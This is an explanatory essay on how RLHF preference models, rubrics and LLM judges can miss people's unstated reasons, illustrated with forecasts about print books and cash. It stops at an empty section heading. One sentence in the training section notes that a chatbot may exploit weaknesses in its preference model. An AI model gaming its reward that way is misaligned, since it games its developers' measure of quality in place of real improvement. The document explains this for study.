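# Do preference models miss people's unstated reasons? Evidence from print books, cash and vinyl records

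## How preference models learn, and where a reason can be lost

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that gives a higher score to whichever of two things people would prefer. AI developers use these models to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, the preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count it among the most influential ways of bringing human preferences into a language model.

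A preference model's score represents all the reasons behind people's choices. Some are practical and easy to state, such as one answer being correct or one product being cheaper. Others involve sensation, ritual or identity. Whether preference models favour the practical, easily stated reasons is an open question, which print books, cash and vinyl records help to illustrate. Forecasters expected digital substitutes to replace all three, but in each case the replacement stalled or reversed. These cases show how a prediction can leave out a reason. They do not by themselves prove that AI models miss such reasons, because people made the forecasts without any reward model.

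### From a choice to a score

Training begins with a prompt and two answers to it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of about 40,000 such comparisons. For each prompt, they generated answers with two different models from a set of 17 and showed the pair to three to five raters. Each rater rated the pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and explained the rating in one or two sentences.

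In the standard recipe the preference model receives very little of this: the prompt, the two texts, and which text won. Developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

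P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

For each choice a person made, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer 73%, and 1.31 if it gave it 27%. The program then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Economists have used the same mathematics for decades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the Bradley–Terry formula with the binary logit, the standard economic model of a choice between two options.

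The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. Liu and colleagues show a further consequence using a simplified model in which the score is a weighted sum of features. The probability then depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the difference between A and B on that feature. If A and B are alike on a feature, the difference is zero, and the choice carries no information about how much people care about it.

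### Training against the score, a rubric or a judge

Once the preference model is ready, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, multiplied by a strength that the developers set. The score is imperfect, so without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the preference model instead of getting better.

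The penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point in every respect, but it doesn't specially protect qualities that the score leaves out. If a warm tone doesn't raise the score and takes up space that could go to content that does, training will tend to remove it.

Some developers skip the preference model and use a large language model (LLM) as the grader. This LLM judge may simply be told to rate the answer, or it may be given a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on medical and scientific questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with access to a reference answer, and labelled them by importance. In one version, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The judge answered yes or no on each criterion, and the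 reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so a quality missing from the list earned nothing. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that met all but the optional one would earn 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85.

Written criteria can nonetheless improve training. The version that worked best had the judge read the whole rubric and then give a single mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a test built from clinical conversations, it beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing criteria for each one. But medicine suits the method, because physicians can write down much of what makes a medical answer good, and HealthBench itself grades by rubric.

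How well a model captures people's unstated reasons depends a good deal on its training signal. A preference model learns from raters' choices, whether or not the raters know why they made them. A rubric contains only the criteria that someone managed to put into words. An LLM judge without a rubric isn't limited to written criteria, but it also has no new human choices to correct it, so its scores depend on what it learned about quality in its own training.

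### Kinds of reason

Functional reasons concern a thing's practical qualities, such as its price, speed, storage or accuracy. Sensory reasons concern how it feels, smells, looks or sounds, such as the weight of a hardback. Ritual reasons concern the practices it is part of, such as turning a record over halfway through or slipping a banknote into a birthday card. Identity reasons concern what it shows about its owner, as a wall of books does to visitors. One purchase can rest on several of these reasons, and the categories overlap. A reader who says that paper helps her concentrate, for example, has given a functional reason with a sensory origin.

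People can't always state their functional reasons, and they can state some reasons that aren't functional. Here, a reason is legible if its owner can put it into words and somebody else can check it. "I wear this watch because it was my grandfather's" is legible, though it has nothing to do with telling the time.

Even experts can leave functional features unstated. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's work, reports that he found no scientist who had succeeded from written sources alone. The device needed a short lead at the top, and some builders got this right by copying an existing laser, without knowing that the length mattered. The critique argues that this is a poor example of unspoken knowledge, because nobody in the story *knew*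 anything about the lead. That is a fair point about knowledge, but it changes little for prediction, since the lead affected whether the laser worked even if nobody was aware of it.

The usual word for what people cannot put into words is "tacit", which comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He gives the example that most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. By analogy, a tacit reason influences a person's choice even though the person cannot fully express it.

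Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that Polanyi's term conflates things that stay unsaid for quite different causes. Some knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", such as when somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. In the study of preferences, it corresponds to a reason that nobody asked about. For example, a reader might buy paperbacks so that she can lend them to her sister, and would readily say so, but the questionnaire covered only price and screen quality. One more question would recover her reason, but no question will fully recover a reason that its owner cannot express. Collins observes that the two look alike from outside until someone asks. They also look alike in a dataset, so it helps to have a neutral term, omitted reason, for anything a model or forecast leaves out from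 either cause.

Collins divides the rest into bodily and collective knowledge. Bodily, or somatic, tacit knowledge is the kind people use to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by that formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Bodily knowledge can therefore be described in principle, even though the person who has it can't describe it.

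Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A description of Collins's book at Chicago Reference gives the example of riding in traffic, which depends on knowing what other road users expect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on cases where someone gets the distance wrong, but they have no common wording for the standard. Collins thinks this sort of knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee".

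Collins's categories describe kinds of know-how, so they apply only loosely to preferences. The pleasure of holding a heavy book is closest to the bodily kind. What people infer about someone from their record collection depends on conventions that a group shares and keeps changing, so it is closer to the collective kind. Many people can talk about either, at least in part.

A model may be able to learn a reason that is tacit for a person. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that systems built on neural networks could potentially keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. A model trained on choices can also reward a quality that no rater named. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measure how much better such a model predicts than one limited to written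 criteria and programmed checks, but they do not call the difference tacit knowledge.

### Four places where a reason can drop out

A reason can be lost before the model has any data, if asking people for reasons changes what they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people label preferences under instructions and time pressure. Those instructions often require reasons, and Wang and colleagues required a written justification with every choice. Experiments on ordinary consumers suggest that having to give reasons can change what people choose. If this also happens when people label preferences, the model learns the changed preference, and no later step can undo the change.

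The raters' own explanations are only suggestive evidence of why they chose as they did. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series, reports that raters drew on all five attributes of the project's rating scheme when they wrote their justifications. Those attributes may have decided their choices, or may just have been the terms that came to mind most easily. Wang and colleagues also discarded pairs on which even the three closest raters disagreed widely, because the task might be "overly subjective" or raters might have missed something important. This filter removes careless work, but it can also remove differences of taste.

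A reason may also shape a rater's choice without appearing in the model's input. A language model can process the words "the smell of old paper", but if neither of the descriptions being compared mentions smell, the model can learn to predict the choice only from what they do contain. The missing information can also be about the person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is an invented chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The model does not receive anyone's income, so it learns that people in general dislike hearing about the grant, and the students who need it hear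 less about it.

Identity reasons are especially vulnerable to this because they differ from person to person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when such differences are hidden, standard training ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking ignores how strongly people feel. If ten readers in a hundred would give up a great deal to keep paper and ninety slightly prefer a screen, the screen wins nine comparisons in ten and ranks higher.

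A preference model learns nothing about a feature, even one present in the input, if the two options in a pair never differ on it. This follows from the arithmetic of differences above, and it happens in practice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot produces only secular replies, raters have to choose between two of those, and their choices can't show that some of them would have preferred a religious reply.

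To see how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers prepared to express different values, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely. The models' answers in English clustered around secular and self-expressive values, and 60 to 80% of sets of four had no answer that stressed tradition, or none that stressed economic and physical security. An LLM judge classified the answers. It was 80 to 91% accurate on examples of known type, so the shares are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for the judge's errors to explain. The models did have the knowledge to give more varied answers. When the researchers asked a model for four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

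Written criteria can also lose a reason, because whoever writes the list may leave it out. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note that telling judges what to attend to also lets them ignore everything else. Rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and to neglect requirements that the prompt only implies. In one set of difficult comparisons that the survey covers, replacing these with human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of judgements by an average of 27%.

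Chen and colleagues also report a theorem that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely fails to predict some possible pattern of preferences. The theorem rules out a universal rubric, but it doesn't show how far a good rubric for novels or banknotes would fall short of what people want from them.

### What an omitted reason is worth: the e-book example

The effect of losing a reason can be measured on the score scale, as in this example with invented numbers. A novel is sold as a print book and an e-book. An analyst has estimated from other purchases how much readers care about price and convenience, which together favour the e-book by 1.0. A model with only these inputs has r(print) − r(e-book) = −1.0 and predicts that 1 / (1 + exp(1.0)), or 27%, of buyers will choose print.

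Now suppose that 60% of buyers choose print. By the same formula, a 60% share corresponds to a lead of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.4. The model predicted that print would trail by 1.0, so the omitted reasons add about 1.4 in print's favour, which is more than the combined effect of price and convenience.

That 1.4 is a remainder. It may include the feel of paper and the look of a full shelf, but it also includes any functional reason the analyst forgot, such as the resale value of a used copy, and any error in the original 1.0. The number doesn't show whether buyers could have explained their reasons if asked.

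Choice modellers usually account for such a remainder by adding a constant term, a fixed number that belongs to one option regardless of its measured features. In *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling*, a paper on transport, Tardiff (1978) explains that the constants allow for excluded variables whose effects differ between the options. With a constant of 1.4 for print, the model correctly predicts a print share of 60%. It can also handle modest changes. If e-books become cheaper and their practical advantage grows from 1.0 to 1.5, the model predicts 48% for print, where a model with no constant would predict 18%. The analyst can get a usable forecast without knowing what the 1.4 consists of, provided that the omitted reasons stay the same.

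Leaving out the constant also distorts the other coefficients, because they then absorb the effects of the missing reasons. Tardiff illustrates this with a hypothetical town where one in ten men and one in ten women take the bus. Sex makes no difference there, but a model without a constant gives it a coefficient of −2.2, which looks like a strong effect. Similarly, if the analyst fitted a model to the novel's sales with no constant and with "cheap and convenient" as the only feature, that feature would get a coefficient of −0.4, as if readers disliked low prices and convenience.

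A neural preference model usually has no separate constant for each product, but it can use the product's name in the same way. If raters often favour answers that recommend a paperback, the model can learn to score answers higher when they contain the word "paperback", even if it has no information about paper.

The difficulty comes with a product that nobody has yet been able to choose. Imagine an e-reader with flexible pages that turn, as cheap and convenient as an ordinary e-book. If it offers readers none of what the 1.4 represents, print keeps its 60% share against the new device. If it offers all of it, print falls to 27%. Past sales of print and e-books can't show which would happen, because the constant combines the feel of the page with the shelf, the habit and everything else. The problem was harder when the e-book itself was new, because forecasters' long records covered choices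 between hardbacks and paperbacks, which are both made of paper.

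## Print books and the forecast that e-books would overtake them

In 2014 the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) forecast that e-books would outsell printed books in the UK by 2018. Print still leads by a wide margin. The case is useful because PwC's staff told reporters what they expected to drive the change, and Deloitte, a rival firm, looked at different reasons and soon afterwards predicted that print would hold its position.

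### What PwC expected

Each year PwC publishes a five-year outlook for entertainment and media. The 2014 edition forecast that the UK consumer e-book market, which excludes textbooks and professional manuals, would grow from £380 million to £1 billion by 2018, according to BBC News' *E-books to outsell print by 2018 says new report*. Sales of printed books would fall by a third over the same period, to £912 million according to The Independent's *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says*. Those figures imply that print sales started at about £1.37 billion and, if PwC was counting from 2013, that e-book sales would grow by about 21% a year.

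For the United States, PwC's Chris Lederer told the trade magazine Publishers Weekly that consumer books would reach "a tipping point in aggregate in 2018". PwC expected US consumer revenue from print and physical audio to shrink by 6.0% a year to $7.95 billion, which implies a starting point of about $10.8 billion. An earlier edition of the outlook had put the turning point sooner. In paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016?*, PwC's projection gave e-books half of the US trade market by 2016. ("Trade" is the publishers' word for books sold to the general public.)

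PwC worked from past sales data from confidential and proprietary sources, so outsiders can't reconstruct the calculation. But Lederer's remarks to Publishers Weekly show some of the reasoning. Readers of romance and science fiction had moved to e-books first, and PwC expected non-fiction, books with colour photographs and children's books to "start to catch up". PwC was therefore treating the difference between genres as a matter of timing. If parents want paper picture books for reasons that romance readers don't share, the shift in romance is no reason to expect the same shift in children's books.

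The other causes PwC cited in the US were the closure of bookshops, the loss of shelf space, and a generation born between 1979 and 1989 that had become the heaviest group of readers and bought more online. In the UK, it expected half the population to own a tablet or e-reader by 2018. Its partner Phil Stokes attributed the growth to the internet and "consumers' love of new technology". That love is more an emotional reason than a functional one, but PwC gave reporters no reason of either kind why anyone would keep buying print books.

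Deloitte's *Print is alive and well* (2015) predicted that print would bring in more than 80% of the world's book revenue that year. It cited a British study in which 62% of people aged 16 to 24 preferred buying print to e-books, because they liked to collect books, liked the smell and wanted full bookshelves. Young people could give these reasons in a survey, so a forecaster who left them out could have learned some of them by asking.

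Deloitte had an easier task, though, because it was forecasting only one year ahead, and e-book sales in the US, UK and Canada had already flattened or slowed during 2014. That spring, Tim Waterstone, who founded the British bookshop chain Waterstones and so had an interest in print sales, had pointed to a falling American e-book share. Anyone who gave enough weight to the latest sales could have reached Deloitte's answer without knowing that readers like the smell of books.

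### What happened to sales

In the US, print brought in 76.3% of trade revenue in 2025, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. Hardcovers and paperbacks earned publishers $15.8 billion, about twice what PwC had forecast for 2018, although the two totals were calculated differently and the later one reflects seven more years of inflation. The association's figures for January to September 2026, reported by Albanese (2026) in *With Three Quarters in the Books, U.S. Publishing Revenue Up 6.4%*, show paperback revenue up 12.2% on the year before, hardcover revenue up 4.3% and e-book revenue down 3.3%. E-books made up about 10.3% of trade revenue in that period, against 71.3% for hardcovers and paperbacks together. Digital audio, at 12.3%, now earns these publishers more than e-books do.

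British readers spent £1.81 billion on printed books in 2025, 0.5% less than in 2024, according to The Independent's *The UK's top-selling book and bestselling author for 2025 revealed* (2026). That is twice what PwC forecast for 2018 and about a third above the starting point its forecast implied, though part of the rise reflects higher prices. Print sales passed £1 billion earlier in 2026 than in any previous year, according to The Bookseller's *A record year looms as print sales pass £1bn*.

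E-book revenue in the UK is harder to determine. Print Business' *Publishing figures prove books retain their appeal* puts publishers' consumer revenue for 2025 at £2.1 billion from print, £558 million from digital formats and £255 million from audiobooks. The totals add up only if the digital figure includes audiobooks, which leaves about £300 million for e-books. The comparison with PwC's £1 billion forecast is loose, because PwC was forecasting the size of the UK market, while the £300 million is what publishers received, including from exports. Even so, the retailers' share is too small to explain the difference.

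PwC had changed its view by the end of the original forecast period. *Gutenberg's Revenge* (2018), an article in PwC's magazine *strategy+business*, reports the firm's new forecast that printed books would grow by about 1% a year worldwide until 2022. In the US, e-book revenue had fallen for three years running, to $1.1 billion in 2017. PwC's error was much smaller worldwide. In 2014 it had expected consumer print and audio books to bring in $46.0 billion in 2018, and it later put the 2017 total at $47.8 billion.

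The explanations in the 2018 article were also new. A spokeswoman for the American publishers cited the feel of the paper, the smell of the books and the pleasure of displaying a library at home. An editor at Publishers Weekly cited screen fatigue. James DePonte, a PwC partner, observed that print buyers tend to be older and that the baby boomers would be around for some time. In 2014 PwC had argued that print would shrink because of the rise of younger readers, but Deloitte reported that 92% of American book readers aged 18 to 29 had read in print in 2013, more than the average for all ages. Explanations are easy to find after the event, so each one needs separate evidence.

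### The feel of a book, and the feeling of owning it

The best experimental evidence concerns ownership. *Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods* (Atasoy and Morewedge, 2018) reports five experiments on photographs, books and films. In the one that used real money, an assistant dressed as the American revolutionary Paul Revere posed for photographs with 86 tourists at a church in Boston. The researchers randomly gave each tourist either an instant print or an emailed digital picture, and invited a donation of any size. The median donation was $3 for a print and $1 for a digital picture. The tourists paid before they could examine the photograph, and both groups guessed that it cost about $2.90 to produce.

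In another experiment, 401 online workers stated the most they would pay for a copy of a Harry Potter novel or a Batman film. Each person considered one item in one format. For the novel, the average was $9.59 in print and $6.94 on Kindle. People expected to feel more ownership of the printed copy (6.12 out of 7) than of the Kindle copy (4.88), but they expected to enjoy reading the two about equally (5.83 and 5.80).

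Those enjoyment ratings are evidence against the idea that readers pay extra for the pleasure of turning paper pages, but they don't rule it out. Nobody compared the formats side by side, and a single question about enjoying a popular novel may mostly measure how much people like the novel.

Atasoy and Morewedge then estimated how much of the price difference came from the sense of ownership. For the book and film together, people offered $3.34 more for the physical version. Ownership accounted for $0.96 of this, with a wide margin of error ($0.21 to $2.08). The belief that physical copies last longer accounted for $0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining $2.18, about two thirds of the difference, was unexplained. As in the earlier novel example, this remainder could include sensory or functional reasons, or the habit of expecting print to cost more.

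A test with textbooks separates ownership from the experience of reading. The researchers told 275 business students that a course textbook would have no resale value, then asked what they would pay to buy it or to rent it for 180 days. To buy, students offered an average of $87.81 for paper and $44.90 for a digital copy. To rent, they offered $58.97 and $47.17, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A rented paper book feels the same as a bought one and is just as easy to study from, so neither the feel of paper nor better comprehension can explain most of the $43 gap among buyers. Students also offered no more to buy a digital copy than to rent one, which suggests that the gap didn't come from a functional reason such as wanting to keep the book for reference.

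In an experiment that offered a *Star Wars* film at a fixed price of $15.99, people who considered the series an important part of themselves were more likely to buy the DVD than the download. Those who identified with it less showed no such preference. The evidence here is weaker, because the result fell just short of statistical significance under two other ways of scoring identification.

In the last experiment, 202 people said how much they would pay for a new book by an author they liked. They again offered more for print, and the difference remained after adjusting for what they thought each version cost to make and to buy. The part of the difference attributed to a sense of ownership was about twice as large among people with a strong need for control as among those with a weak one.

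Feeling that a thing is one's own is partly a practical matter. *Paper cuts and inky fingers* (Ahmed, 2026), a magazine column on young people's taste for physical media, mentions fans who buy one novel in several special covers. It also mentions people with a practical complaint, who have realised that the films they pay to stream can disappear without warning. In the Harry Potter and Batman experiment, however, durability explained little once the researchers had accounted for ownership.

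Together, the experiments make it likely that many people would choose print at equal prices, and that ownership is part of the reason. Four of the five relied on hypothetical purchases, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to sales.

### Concentration and comprehension

Students who prefer paper often give a practical reason. Baron, Calixte and Havewala (2017), in *The persistence of print among university students*, surveyed 429 students in five countries. Nearly 92% said they concentrated best in print. If the cost were the same, about four fifths would choose print, both for study and for pleasure. *Beyond the Surveys*, which draws on more than 21,000 students in 33 countries, reports a consistent preference for print in academic reading. Students are a narrow group, and much of their reading is for their courses, but their answers show that a preference for paper can be practical and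 easy to explain.

Reading tests partly support the students. Delgado, Vargas and colleagues (2018), in *Don't throw away your printed books*, combined 54 studies with 171,055 participants. Each study compared similar texts on paper and on screen, without hyperlinks or other digital extras. Comprehension was 0.21 standard deviations lower on screens, both in studies where each person read in one medium and in studies where everyone read in both. If scores follow a bell curve, the average screen reader would score at about the 42nd percentile of paper readers.

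That effect is small, and it is weakest for books people read for pleasure, such as novels, which are narrative and read without a deadline. Delgado and colleagues found a consistent advantage for paper with informational texts and with mixtures of informational and narrative texts, but not with narrative texts alone. The advantage was also larger when readers had a time limit. In an earlier experiment that they describe, screen readers under time pressure scored lower and were more overconfident about their scores, but the difference disappeared when people could take as long as they liked.

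The advantage of paper grew between 2000 and 2017, which makes it hard to argue that readers only needed time to get used to screens. *Study: Digital Leisure Reading Does Little to Improve Reading Comprehension for Students*, a press release from the American Educational Research Association, describes a later meta-analysis of reading habits. The researchers suggest that devices distract readers and that much online text is short and simple. The finding may persuade some parents to buy paper books, but it is weaker evidence about e-books because children scrolling through posts also count as digital readers.

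Digital formats have a larger share of sales in academic publishing than in the consumer market. If comprehension were the main reason print survived, the reverse should be true, because academic texts are informational. According to Print Business, British publishers earned £568 million from printed academic books in 2025 and £482 million from digital ones, a digital share of 46%. E-books make up roughly 11% of the consumer market. Libraries do much of the academic buying and care about remote access and storage, so these sales don't show that scholars like screens, but they do show that other considerations easily outweigh a small gain in comprehension. That gain may help to explain why students prefer paper textbooks, but it can explain very little of the survival of the printed novel.

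### Prices and uncounted e-books

A forecast that e-books would win on price depends on their staying cheap. Amazon had sold many new e-books for about $10. In 2010, as Apple prepared to open an e-book store, five large publishers adopted contracts that let them, rather than the retailer, set the price. According to strategy+business, Apple's e-books cost $13 to $15. In 2012 the US Justice Department sued Apple and the publishers for colluding to raise prices, and Apple eventually paid $450 million. The settlements let retailers discount again for a time, but by the end of 2015 the largest publishers had new contracts that restored their control over prices.

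By 2018 e-books had largely lost their price advantage. Amazon was selling *The President Is Missing*, a bestselling thriller by Bill Clinton and James Patterson, for $17.99 in hardcover, $14.99 as an e-book and $12.38 in paperback. In music and film, by contrast, a streaming subscription gave people a huge catalogue for about $10 a month, and PwC expected sales of physical music and video to keep falling. Book subscriptions cost about the same, but the largest publishers kept their titles out of them.

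Many readers care about price. When the market-research firm Mintel surveyed book buyers in April 2014, four in ten chose between print and digital on price alone, and a third of e-book buyers preferred print books. A rise in e-book prices could lead both groups to return to print without any change in what they liked.

Price and ownership also jointly affect which format people buy. Atasoy and Morewedge's participants would pay $2.65 more for a printed Harry Potter than for a Kindle copy. At Amazon's old price of $10, the e-book of a new thriller would have cost about $8 less than the $17.99 hardcover, a gap far larger than that premium. At $14.99, it cost only $3 less than the hardcover and was more expensive than the paperback. This is a rough calculation from one survey and one title, but it shows how a modest attachment to paper could decide many purchases once publishers had narrowed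 the price gap.

Price alone doesn't explain the timing. E-book sales kept growing for several years after the publishers took control of prices in 2010, and they flattened in 2014, before most of the new contracts took effect. Higher prices explain the decline from 2015 to 2017 better than they explain the earlier flattening.

Part of the apparent decline may also come from how sales are counted. The American association's monthly figures come from about 1,400 publishers, so they miss e-books that authors publish themselves through Amazon. Amazon had more than 83% of the US e-book market in 2017, and it refused to give strategy+business its sales figures. The association's annual report draws partly on research on self-publishing, but that is still an estimate.

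Surveys of readers can pick up some of the missing sales. NielsenIQ's *The UK Book Consumer 2025* found that e-books and audiobooks made up about a third of British book purchases by number, but digital formats bring in about a fifth of publishers' consumer revenue. Cheap and self-published e-books probably account for much of the difference, since a 99p novel counts as one purchase but adds little revenue.

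PwC's forecast would still be wrong with better counting, though by less. Print still accounts for about two thirds of purchases in the British survey, even with audiobooks counted as digital. In the US, the e-book revenue missing from the monthly figures would have to be about six times the recorded amount for e-books to equal hardcovers and paperbacks.

### The kinds of print that did collapse

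Not every print publication did well. Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing its volumes in 2012. *Book, Newspaper & Magazine Publishing in the UK* (Kao, 2025) describes newspaper publishers in Britain, Germany and France losing revenue from both printed copies and printed advertisements. Deloitte observed in 2015 that young people's aversion to printed newspapers and magazines did not extend to books.

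People had sensory, ritual and identity reasons to prefer printed newspapers and encyclopaedias too. They read the paper over breakfast, and visitors could learn something about a household from the set of encyclopaedias on its shelf. But the functional gains from going digital were very large. Online news is more recent than a paper printed overnight, and much of it is free. An online encyclopaedia is searchable and takes up no shelf space, and editors can update it the day a fact changes. A novel gains much less, because most people read it from beginning to end and its text stays the same.

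PwC's functional reasoning was sound for some kinds of print, and a forecaster who added a fixed bonus for paper would have been wrong about newspapers. Readers would stay with paper only if their attachment to it outweighed what they would gain by switching, and for books that gain shrank when e-book prices rose.

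## Cash and the forecast of a cashless society

In January 2016 John Cryan, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that cash probably wouldn't exist in ten years. Ten years later, people in the euro area still used notes and coins for more than two in five purchases in shops. That share was far lower than when Cryan spoke, so he was right that cash use would decline, which makes cash a more mixed case than print. Several governments have since passed laws to keep cash from disappearing.

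### What the forecasters counted

Cryan saw no need for cash, which he called "terribly inefficient and expensive" (Crimmins, 2016, *Deutsche CEO predicts cash will be gone in a decade*, Reuters). These reasons are functional and partly reflect a bank's interests, since banks pay to transport, count and guard cash. According to tralac's *Bank chief*, he also thought governments should want cash to go because payments would become easier to trace. So he had noticed cash's privacy, the feature people in later surveys value most, but he saw its loss as a benefit.

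In 2018, Niklas Arvidsson, Jonas Hedman and Björn Segendorf forecast the decline of cash in Sweden. They surveyed retailers, estimated what it cost a shop to handle cash, and calculated that once cash fell below about 7% of transactions, accepting it would cost a typical shop more than it earned on those sales. Projecting from a trend, they expected Sweden to reach that point on 24 March 2023. They explicitly reasoned that cash would disappear when shopkeepers lost money on it.

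### Falling use and a steady wish to keep cash

Since 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed how people pay. For its *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area 2024*, about 41,000 people in 18 countries recorded a day's payments in a diary and answered questions about their attitudes. The German and Dutch central banks collected their own data. EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026) reports on the latest round, which had 51,551 respondents and ended in May 2026.

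| Year | Cash share of payments in shops and other physical places | People who prefer cash in a shop | People who call the option of paying cash important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 79% | 32% | – |
| 2019 | 72% | 27% | – |
| 2022 | 59% | 22% | 60% |
| 2024 | 52% | 22% | 62% |
| 2026 | 44% | 22% | 62% |

The 2016 survey used different methods, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the rest. The steepest fall, from 72% to 59%, spans the pandemic. In 2026 cards narrowly overtook cash for the first time, with 45% of payments, and phones and other mobile devices made up 9%. Cash use still varies widely by country. Le Quotidien's *Zone euro : les paiements en carte dépassent ceux en espèces* (2026) gives a range from 18% in the Netherlands to 58% in Slovenia, with France at 36% and Germany at 51%. Between 2022 and 2024 the share rose by 8 points in Finland and 1 point in the Netherlands,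 two of the countries that use cash least, but the Dutch share then fell by 4 points.

Since 2022 the share of payments made in cash has dropped by 15 points, while people's stated preferences have barely moved. Part of the explanation is that more shops accept cashless payment. Customers reported that they could have paid without cash in 81% of transactions in 2022 and 89% in 2024. The remaining 19% and 11% must have been cash-only. Subtracting these from the total cash shares leaves the cash payments people made when they had another option, which were 40% of all transactions in 2022 and 41% in 2024. On this rough calculation, the whole decline between those two years came from the spread of card terminals, and none of it from people choosing cash less often when they had a choice. The figures are rounded and rely on customers knowing what a shop accepts, so they could miss a small change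 in taste.

A model trained only on payments, without data on which methods each shop accepted, would treat a rise in card payments after a café installed a card terminal as a change in what its customers like. This is the problem of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe for reward models.

Asking people which payment method they prefer can also mislead. In 2024 only 22% said they preferred cash, yet cash made up 52% of payments. The ECB points out that its question didn't distinguish small purchases from large ones, and people used cash for 68% of payments of €5 or less. Someone might think of the weekly shop and tell the survey they prefer cards, then buy a coffee and a newspaper with coins, so that their payment diary shows mostly cash.

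### What a model of payments would conclude about the option

People may want to keep an option they rarely use, such as a spare key. Someone who nearly always pays by card might still want shops to take cash, for example because the card network could fail, she may one day want to buy something privately, or her father may not be able to manage a payment app. In the 2024 survey, 9% of people said they needed help with digital payments.

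Choice modellers have a standard formula for what an extra option is worth. It compares the expected score of a person's best choice with the option and without it. In a model of the Bradley–Terry kind, the difference comes to

ln(1 + exp(r(cash) − r(other))) = −ln(1 − s)

where s is cash's share of payments. With the ECB's shares, the value of being able to pay in cash was 0.89 in 2022, 0.73 in 2024 and 0.58 in 2026. A model trained only on payments would therefore conclude that the option had lost about a third of its value in four years. Over the same period the share of people who called it important went from 60% to 62% and stayed there. The two measures have different units, and people could all have come to care a little less while still answering "important", but nothing in the survey suggests a fall of a third.

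The formula goes wrong because it estimates how much an option matters from how often people choose it. Imagine a shopper who makes 100 trips a year, pays by card on 99 of them, and uses cash once, when the card network is down. Without cash, she would have gone home without food that day. Cash has a share of 1%, so the formula values the option at 0.01 per trip, close to nothing. This implies that cash was better by only about one point on the score scale when she chose it. A modeller who knew about the outage could correct this, but the payment record shows only a grocery purchase made in cash.

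Payment data also contain almost no choices between having the option to pay cash and not having it. In both 2022 and 2024, people reported that they paid or could have paid with cash in 95% of shop transactions. A model can learn very little about how much people value a feature that is nearly always present, as with the chatbot answers that never varied in their values. To find out what people would give up to keep cash, a researcher would need to observe them choosing between shops that take it and shops that don't, or ask them directly.

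People's individual choices can also add up to a result they don't want. Each card payment makes accepting cash slightly less worthwhile for a shop, and the customer has no reason to consider that. A forecaster who projects the trend may predict the outcome correctly and still be wrong to call it what people prefer.

### The reasons people give

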